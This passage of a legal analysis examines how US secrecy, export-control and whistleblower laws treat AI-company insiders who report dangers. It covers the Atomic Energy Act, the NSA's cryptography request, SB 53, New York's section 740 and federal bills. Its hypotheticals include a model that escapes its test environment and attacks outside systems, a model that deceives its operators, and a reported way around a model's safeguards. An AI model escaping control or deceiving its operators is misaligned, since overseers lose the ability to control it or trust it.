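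The government tested this reading in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. Morland said he wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban in March because he thought the possible harm was too grave and irreversible.

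The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the Constitution lets the government stop people from publishing ideas they worked out themselves, so the case is weak support for the born-secret rule. It also shows that a ban does little once several people can make the same discovery.

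Motive matters more under this Act than under the Espionage Act. The maximum sentence for disclosing Restricted Data is life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years if they only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. A safety researcher would almost certainly face the lesser charge, if any.

The rule already affects AI testing. If a model correctly answers a question about nuclear weapon design, the log needed as evidence of the danger may be Restricted Data, which company staff without clearances may not lawfully share. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to test for this risk. An insider at a company without such an arrangement would be wise to report that the model answered the question but leave out the answer. Congress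 has not created a born-secret category for cyberattacks, biology or AI itself.

### Export controls

Export controls are the broadest of these laws because they can apply to unclassified knowledge owned entirely by a private company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items and decides which destination countries require a licence for each.

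Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If an American engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a German colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to Germany. Letting the colleague read a document can also count. Permanent residents and refugees are treated as Americans for this purpose, but many AI researchers are neither.

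A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A violation is wilful if the person knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they meant no harm. The department can also impose a civil penalty without proving fault. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, which the department raises for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

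Even so, most AI technology isn't on the control list, so an insider could send an ordinary test report to a British government institute without a licence. A report that explained how to build "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, would be more of a problem, because the technology for developing such software has been on the list since 2022. But the Commerce Department exempted "vulnerability disclosure", in which someone reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, and the sharing of information needed to respond to a cyber incident. Export law therefore already contains a small safety exemption, which would fit a report to a software maker whose product the model had broken into. It fits a report to a foreign safety institute less well, because the institute may not be responsible for fixing anything.

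The regulations also generally exempt published information, meaning unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions, as in a library book or on an open website. The exemption generally covers a manuscript that an author sends to a newspaper or journal for publication too. As written, the rule therefore treats whistleblowers more leniently for the more damaging kind of disclosure. An insider who confidentially emails a controlled training method to a foreign institute may be committing an export offence, while one who gives it to a newspaper to print can at least argue that she is exempt. A court might well refuse to let a leaker benefit from her own unauthorised publication, and she would still face trade secret claims.

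The laws differ in what triggers them and in what a prosecutor must prove.

| Law | How AI knowledge comes under it | Longest prison term | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, § 793 | It relates to national defence and the government holds it closely | 10 years | Wilful disclosure; for spoken information, also reason to expect harm to the US or help to a foreign country |
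| Espionage Act, § 798 | It concerns codes or interception and an agency has restricted it | 10 years | Knowing and wilful disclosure |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The company applies for a patent and receives an order | 2 years | Knowledge of the order and wilful disclosure |
| Atomic Energy Act | It is about nuclear weapons or the material for them | Life, or 10 years | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation; for the lower maximum, reason to expect this |
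| Export Control Reform Act | It is on the control list, or the government has told the company to get a licence | 20 years | Knowledge that the export is unlawful; no fault needed for a civil penalty |

### From model weights to whole models

The government first tried to control AI model weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The "AI Diffusion Rule" required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that few if any models had then reached. The rule included exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries. Under this rule, an insider who took weights abroad as evidence would have risked being charged with an export violation as well as theft.

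The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The department gave as its reason that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about chips and overseas data centres, formally repeals the old rule and states that the department had never enforced it. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

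In between, the same administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that were in some ways much stricter. Anthropic released the models on June 9, 2026, and received a letter from the Commerce Department on the afternoon of June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate its users by nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported the order within hours, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed it. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the letter also warned of criminal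 and civil penalties.

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind it. The department can set interim controls on technology essential to national security, and it can tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it control such access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

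On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the partial release that day. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

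The episode began when, according to Mayer Brown, another US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would give users access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, so it was well placed to judge who was right. But Anthropic now needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff use the model, so restricting access in response to the warning may have shut out people who could check it.

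Letters of this kind create another problem for insiders, because the government doesn't publish them. Anthropic announced that it had received one, but another company might not. An engineer there could show a foreign colleague how a model fails without knowing that her company needs a licence for the demonstration. If she doesn't know, she is unlikely to be guilty of a wilful violation. The department could still seek a civil penalty, although she could argue that its letter bound only the company.

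### The NSA and cryptography

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transactions secret. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account and added that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a pause.

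Nobody disputes the discoveries themselves. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reported that these private conversations had begun in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. VandeHei also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

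Warning people that a particular cipher has a mathematical flaw also gives away the secret, because it tells an attacker where to look, and a capable attacker with a similar AI model may need little more. By contrast, an insider can warn people that a model has escaped from its test environment without telling an attacker how to repeat the escape. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. But keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, because everyone who relies on the cipher needs to replace it, which can take years.

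The companies and the government responded by publishing the remedy before the method. On December 2 the NSA urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, but said they would move up their own migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. This was a sensible compromise because a bank can change its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails. Its weakness is that outsiders have to trust the companies and the NSA about how urgent the problem is.

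An engineer who thought in October that the public was waiting too long would have found it hard to tell whether she could legally disclose the findings. The companies made the discoveries themselves, apparently at their own expense, so the ordinary rules of classification would not cover them. Ignoring a request to pause is also not in itself a crime. But if the NSA had formally restricted the findings, prosecutors could try to charge her under section 798. They would have to argue that encryption used by both the government and the public counts as a "cryptographic system of the United States", as the section requires. Her lawyer would contest that, and would add that the First Amendment protects the publication of mathematics. The export control list also includes technology for codebreaking systems, so even explaining the work privately to a foreign colleague might need a licence.

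The reported request for a small team would change her position most. If the team's members received clearances and worked under a classified contract, their later results could be classified even though the research began as a private project. The government could have arranged this with the company's agreement alone, without a new law or a court order.

The NSA has tried to restrain cryptographers before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional association of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could break export law. The researchers gave their talks anyway, and in the early 1980s the agency settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication. An engineer at an AI company has less freedom than an academic to refuse such a request, because her employer can agree to it on her behalf and then enforce the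 agreement through her contract.

Secret supervision may already extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the cooperation over encryption was smart. The arrangement may well prevent some dangerous releases. But an insider who believes the agency has missed a danger can't learn from public records what it examined or whether anyone has already reported the danger to it.

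### Channels for cleared contractors

An insider with a security clearance can still lawfully report dangers involving classified information to an authorised recipient. This is usually an inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates a federal agency. The Defense Department has its own inspector general, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a group.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also gives employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies a route to Congress, though the agency learns of the complaint first. The whistleblower takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the whistleblower can contact the committees directly,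 but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and must follow instructions on how to make contact securely.

The definition of an urgent concern fits AI safety poorly. It covers a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, and it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A contractor who finds that a model built for an intelligence agency deceives its operators has a good case that this is an urgent concern. If she thinks the agency shouldn't use such models, officials can call that a policy disagreement. A classified model for Army logistics may not involve an intelligence activity. If it doesn't, she would go to the Defense Department's inspector general under different rules.

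Officials can also keep a complaint from reaching Congress. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. He released it only after public pressure. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to being fired. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night.

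Employees of intelligence contractors have weaker protection from retaliation than employees of other contractors. Federal law forbids agencies and companies from punishing them for reporting to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. This covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. But these employees must rely on internal investigations and a review panel, and have no clear right to sue. Employees of most other federal contractors can go to court if the agency doesn't give them a remedy, but the statutes that grant this right exclude disclosures connected with the intelligence agencies. Losing a security clearance can also end a career in this field, and courts are very reluctant to second-guess an agency's decision to revoke one.

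The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026), passed on April 29, 2026, would delete the exclusions for intelligence work from both contractor statutes and expressly name the intelligence agencies. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on July 20. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) leaves the exclusions in place and doesn't mention the intelligence agencies. Both versions would protect former employees who made their disclosures before they left, as well as contractors who refuse an order to break the law. Both would also stop companies from using private agreements to waive these rights. The chambers must agree on one text before the bill can become law.

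Only the Senate version of the bill would help a contractor testing an AI model for the NSA. It would let her use the same remedies as a contractor at the Department of Agriculture. Neither version would give her immunity from prosecution or let her take classified information to the press.

The researcher whose company's model can escape has far more options if none of her material is classified. She can tell her manager, though if he is a foreign national without permanent residence she should first check whether the technology needs a licence. She can show the test results to an American regulator or a member of Congress, because that is not an export, though the trade secret problems still apply. She can usually send the results to the foreign safety institute too, unless they contain controlled technology or a government letter restricts the model, but she should get advice before sending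 the training method or the weights. She can give a journalist the bare warning without breaching export law. If the same findings come from a classified contract, she can tell her manager only if he has the right clearance and needs the information for his work. She should take them to an inspector general rather than an ordinary regulator, and to the intelligence committees by the authorised route rather than to a member of Congress of her choice. If she gives them to the foreign institute or the journalist without authorisation, she could go to prison, even if they are true and the warning prevents a disaster.

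## Which safety warnings US law protects from retaliation

An insider who reports a danger without breaking any secrecy law can still lose her job unless a statute protects her report from retaliation. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI companies, so their insiders depend on state law and on federal statutes written for other purposes. Of the several bills that address this gap, two offer protection, but a new law against AI leaks could remove it.

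### Three tests for a warning

Most whistleblower statutes protect an employee who reports a suspected violation of law, even if the violation could not have hurt anyone. An engineer with good grounds to think that her company missed a legal deadline for publishing a safety document meets this test, but a researcher who finds a lethal flaw that no rule addresses does not.

Some statutes also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress put this phrase into the law on federal employees in 1978 to cover serious dangers even when no one has broken a rule. The phrase does not cover vague or remote worries. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. A federal appeals court hearing her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen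 and how bad it would be.

AI researchers will usually find likelihood the hardest of these to show. The invented test report discussed earlier, with 12 escapes in 200 runs, makes an escape look fairly likely. A researcher who has only a theoretical argument that future models will deceive their makers has a much weaker case, although the harm she fears may be far worse.

California introduced a narrower test in 2025. It protects certain reports of a "catastrophic risk", which must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

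Suppose an engineer finds that a fault in a model that helps hospitals set drug doses will probably kill ten patients over the next year. If no rule forbids the fault, she can't report a violation of law. She can easily show a substantial and specific danger, but not a catastrophic risk, because ten deaths are too few and would not come from a single incident.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is lawbreaking by their employer. The report may go to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section doesn't cover contractors, or warnings about dangers that involve no violation of the law. Both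 gaps matter for AI, because companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, and many of the dangers AI poses are too new for any law to address.

The section is also weak for anyone with secret evidence, because one of its subsections leaves employers free to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. A company could therefore say that it dismissed a researcher for handing over secret test results and would not have objected to a report without them. She could partly answer this by citing the federal immunity for trade secret disclosures if she went to an official in confidence about a suspected crime, but that immunity was not written to prevent dismissals.

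### What SB 53 added

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

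These duties help whistleblowers indirectly. A company that claims in its framework to run a safety test it has never run is breaking California law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success. Before it, the same employee would have had to point to some other violation, such as fraud on investors.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger that involve no violation of law, but only from "covered employees". The text from the California Legislature defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The catastrophe must also come about in one of three ways:

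- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The requirement that the model act without oversight leaves a large gap in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If criminals direct a model to attack a hospital network, the attack does not qualify, no matter how many people it could kill.

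Our researcher's job is to test models, so she is probably a covered employee. Her model escapes control and attacks outside systems, which fits two of the three routes. She would still need good grounds to believe that one incident could hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She can make that argument if the model can break into power companies, but her employer will say the risk is much smaller if it has only broken into a software firm.

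Whether SB 53 protects a covered employee also depends on whom she tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups. Nor does it list the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office takes incident reports from companies and the public. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a legal violation to the office, but one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

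SB 53 is stronger than the general law in one respect, because its protection for covered employees has no exception for trade secrets. It also forbids companies from using a contract or policy to stop these disclosures. But the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. An employee working on a military model could easily be left without its protection.

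Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the report accuses. This could let a warning reach the company's leaders even if a manager wants to suppress it. However, LawAI noticed that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she reports a concern in good faith but without reasonable cause, and the company works out who she is, it may be able to punish her.

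### What a covered employee can win

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This rule favours employees, because employers usually control the evidence about why they dismissed somebody. A court can also order the company to take her back while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence.

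An employee who wins a lawsuit under SB 53 can recover her lawyer's fees, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what employees can claim. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A $10,000 fine is no deterrent to a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is more of a deterrent because it could bring out documents and testimony.

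Even if an employee reports a risk without suffering retaliation, the report may not achieve much. The attorney general can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act when no law has been broken, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

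### The late amendments

California's legislature narrowed the whistleblower rules in SB 53 in the last weeks before passing the bill. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traced the main cuts to amendments made between September 2 and 5. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in an analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text. The San Francisco Public Press, which published Winshell's article, asked who had been involved in the changes, but a spokesperson for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said his office was unable to answer.

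The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report. Winshell concluded that SB 53 was weaker than the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and do not require the reported risk to be catastrophic.

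Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people might lead more of them to misuse the protection against companies, and that he took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The risk of unfair reports is real, but the trade secret argument is weak. SB 53 protects only disclosures made to officials or within the company, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a failed test is no more likely to expose a secret than an employee who does the same.

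The law's text supports Wiener, who, when asked, thought that the protection applied "before or after" harm. Winshell's claim that it protects reports only after someone has been hurt goes too far. A covered employee may report a danger resulting from a "foreseeable and material risk", and she needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. Most of the incidents in the definition of a "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that definition helps to decide whose job makes them a covered employee. Rosenberg's remark about a crystal ball is therefore also an exaggeration, though few employees will feel confident estimating whether an accident would injure 40 people or 60.

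The criticism that SB 53 covers too few people is much harder to answer. The expert report that Newsom commissioned had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, but SB 53 leaves out both. An outside evaluator who finds the same escaping model as our researcher has no protection under SB 53. It is also unclear which employees are covered. LawAI thinks "covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

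Some critics would have preferred no special rules. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article, argues that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections. The second point is true only of reports that a company is breaking the law, because section 1102.5 does not cover warnings about dangers that are legal.

### New York and Illinois

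New York protects more people and more warnings through a general whistleblower law. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the state expanded in January 2022, covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects them when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Section 740 would protect the engineer with the faulty drug-dosing model, but SB 53 would not.

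A New York employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes regulators, prosecutors, legislators and courts. Before going to a public body, she must normally try in good faith to tell her employer. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy evidence. If she wins a retaliation case, a court can order her employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages and legal fees. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

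New York also has an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Winshell reported that the act relies on section 740 to protect whistleblowers. This was probably the better choice, because section 740 already covers more people than SB 53 does. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, section 740 will also protect employees who report violations of it.

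In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI insiders to send in reports. The attorney general's office is a public body under section 740, so the law protects a New York employee who reports to it if she reasonably believes the danger exists and has met the rule about telling her employer. Someone who works in San Francisco probably can't rely on New York's law just because she sends her report there.

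Illinois has also followed California, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 inspired a similar framework. Illinois workers can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Like New York, Illinois therefore protects ordinary employees who report such dangers, whereas California protects these reports only when they come from covered employees and the danger is catastrophic.

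### Federal contractors

One existing federal protection may apply more widely in AI companies than their employees realise. The two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors, discussed earlier in connection with classified work, cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Their other categories, such as gross mismanagement, mostly concern the government's contracts or money, but the wording on danger has no such limit.

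A researcher at OpenAI or another AI company with a Defense Department contract could argue that federal law protects her from retaliation for warning a member of Congress or an inspector general about a dangerous commercial model. Her employer would answer that Congress meant to protect only warnings about dangers in contract work. The employer might win, but the literal wording of the statutes favours her. They don't protect reports to the press.

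| Law | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Main outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Not covered | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only if they result from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger | Any public body, usually after telling the employer |
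| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific danger | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| Federal contractor statutes | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most direct federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 its supporters offered a version as SA 6115, an amendment to the annual defence bill. That is a sensible route because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, while most stand-alone bills never get a vote. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

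S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in every state who report any of three kinds of problem: a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A security engineer who reports badly guarded model weights would not have to show that the lapse could endanger lives.

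The wording on danger oddly protects reports of the company's failure to respond, but not reports of the danger itself. An employee might tell her manager about an escaping model on the day she discovers it, before the company has had time to mishandle the danger. If he dismisses her on the spot, the company could argue that she had reported no failure. A court might well reject such an unattractive argument, but the drafters could rule it out by also protecting reports of the danger.

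The bill protects warnings made to a federal regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company. It does not list journalists, and courts are unlikely to add them. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, has a similar list that also omits journalists. The bill also does little for outside testers. It restrains an employer who pays the person for her work, so it would not stop an AI company from cutting off an independent evaluator whose staff are paid by someone else.

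The remedies are much better than California's. An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her legal fees. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. No employment contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

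An employee would have to file her initial complaint within 90 days, because the bill sends it through the procedure in aviation law. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, so an employee who reads only that part could miss the earlier deadline and lose her case.

### The House proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a similar provision in a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026. Section 113 of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has almost the same recipients, remedies and ban on waivers as S. 1792, but differs in what employees may report. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to AI, without mentioning danger or weak security. It then adds "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8)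 and (9). The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from paragraph (8).

This is a clumsy way to protect reports of danger, because paragraph (8) applies to federal employees and people applying for federal jobs, not to engineers at private AI companies. Such an engineer could argue that Congress meant to borrow only the kinds of disclosure listed in the paragraph, since otherwise the wording would not protect most AI workers. That reading is more sensible, but she might have to spend years in court to establish it.

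Obernolte and Trahan then left the provision out of the bill they introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which contains no protection from retaliation. The bill grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced on July 23 and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

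The FRONTIER Act's omission of retaliation protections is strange because the bill would depend heavily on good information. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a company uses only internally. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report safety incidents confidentially to a new under secretary of commerce. The bill would restrict access to these reports inside the government, so an employee who made one might not be identified. If her employer did identify her, nothing in the bill would stop it from firing her.

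### Whether the FRONTIER Act would displace state protection

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing some duties on AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. If it also displaced those laws' whistleblower rules, the bill would leave insiders worse off than they are now.

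The bill probably would not override state protections for whistleblowers. Its preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill describes transparency as disclosure "by a developer" and incident reporting as reporting "by a developer", and it defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns a model. An employee who goes to the attorney general is not the developer, and a rule against firing her does not require the company to disclose anything. The bill also exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so it appears not to override section 1102.5, section 740 or the Illinois Whistleblower Act.

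SB 53's whistleblower section is less secure because it targets AI developers. It survives only if it falls outside the three subjects, and a company might well test that in court. Even if the section survived, SB 53 would lose some of its value. If California could no longer enforce its transparency and incident-reporting duties, employees could hardly report breaches of them.

The FRONTIER Act would replace many of those duties with federal ones, which might extend the protection California employees have. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control caused death or injury. A company that hid a loss of control would be breaking federal law, and an employee could report this with protection under section 1102.5. An employee with the same information in a state without a good whistleblower law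 would not have that protection.

The June discussion draft would displace more state law. Its section 121 would forbid state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though it spares laws of general applicability. SB 53's whistleblower section is better read as regulating how companies treat their employees, but a company could argue that it regulates development because it deals with warnings about models before their release. The draft would at least give Californians a federal replacement in section 113, whereas the FRONTIER Act offers none.

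### The word "lawful"

Both S. 1792 and section 113 protect an employee only for a "lawful act" in providing information. Congress has used the phrase in other whistleblower laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It has a reasonable purpose, since an employee who breaks into her manager's office should not escape punishment by sending a regulator what she finds.

Employers also use the phrase against people who copy documents. An employee of the chemical company Celanese sent confidential files, including colleagues' Social Security numbers, to his personal email account while reporting suspected financial wrongdoing. In 2011 the Department of Labor's review board sent his case back to a judge to decide, among other things, whether he had acted lawfully. The board did not treat a breach of company policy as enough to end the case. The decision is encouraging for insiders, but it concerned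 how he had taken the documents, whereas an AI leak law could make it illegal to give the information to the regulator at all.

Another problem with Section 113 is that the provision it borrows, paragraph (8), protects a federal employee's general disclosure of a substantial and specific danger only if the disclosure is "not specifically prohibited by law" and no executive order requires the information to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court examined the first condition in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* in 2015.

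Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned marshals about a possible plot to hijack airliners. It then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel bills. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, but neither helped, so he told a reporter. The TSA restored the missions after the story appeared and members of Congress objected. In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information without permission.

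The TSA's regulations clearly prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Court had to decide whether a regulation counted as "law". It ruled for him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision, so it must have meant something narrower by "law" alone. The government also argued that the disclosure was prohibited by the statute that told the TSA to make the regulations. The Court disagreed, because that statute left the agency to decide what to keep secret. The two dissenters agreed that a regulation was not enough but thought the statute itself prohibited the disclosure.

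MacLean therefore won because of how Congress had written the secrecy rule. Roberts noted that Congress or the president could deal with any danger the ruling created. A statute that itself criminalized disclosing specified AI secrets would be the kind of prohibition missing in MacLean's case.

Its effect on the two bills would depend on its wording:

| New leak law | Section 113 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
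| Congress itself bans disclosure of certain AI secrets, with no exceptions | Protection lost: the disclosure is prohibited by law and is not a lawful act | Protection lost: it is not a lawful act |
| Congress lets an agency ban disclosure by regulation | *MacLean* helps with the borrowed exclusion, but "lawful act" probably defeats the claim | Protection probably lost for the same reason |
| Congress bans disclosure but permits reports to regulators and Congress | Protection survives for those reports | Protection survives for those reports |

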